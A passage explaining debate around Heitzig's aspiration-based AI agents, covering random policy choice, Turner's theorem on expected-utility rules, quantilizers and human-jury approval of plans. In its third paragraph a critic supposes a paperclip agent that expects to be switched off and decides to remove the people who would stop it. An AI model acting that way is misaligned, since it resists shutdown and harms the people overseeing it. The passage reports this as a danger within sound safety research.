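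Heitzig puts less trust in randomness. He believes the agent should choose its plan by explicit safety criteria, and he sees two problems with drawing uniformly at random from all the policies expected to give a good enough result. Comparing whole policies may take too much computation in complex environments, unless the agent can make the choice one step at a time. Unsafe ways of reaching a goal also may not be rare enough to make a uniform draw safe.

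Heitzig has also questioned whether Turner's conclusion applies to the project's algorithms, because he thought the argument seemed to assume an even draw from some set of policies. But the theorem covers every rule based only on expected utility, including one that accepts any plan whose expected utility is close to a target, so replacing maximization with an aspiration is not enough to escape it. An agent that screens plans by a criterion such as disordering potential does fall outside the theorem, because that criterion depends on what an action makes possible and not just on its expected utility. This supports Heitzig's preference for explicit criteria, although such an agent is safe only if its criteria recognize the harmful plans.

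One critic of the project thinks the main danger is conflict between goals, and doubts that either randomness or a limited goal addresses it. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still expect people to switch it off and decide that the surest way to finish is to remove them. The critic considers quantilizers a dead end because a goal can be far from its logical extreme and still be disastrous for people.

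Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a serious problem, and describes aspirations as a possible ingredient of safety, not a complete plan. He thinks the system should refuse the paperclip task because it would probably interfere with other people's goals. For the most powerful systems, he suggests that a human jury might have to approve each plan, and he expects the jury would reject almost every goal that calls for maximization.
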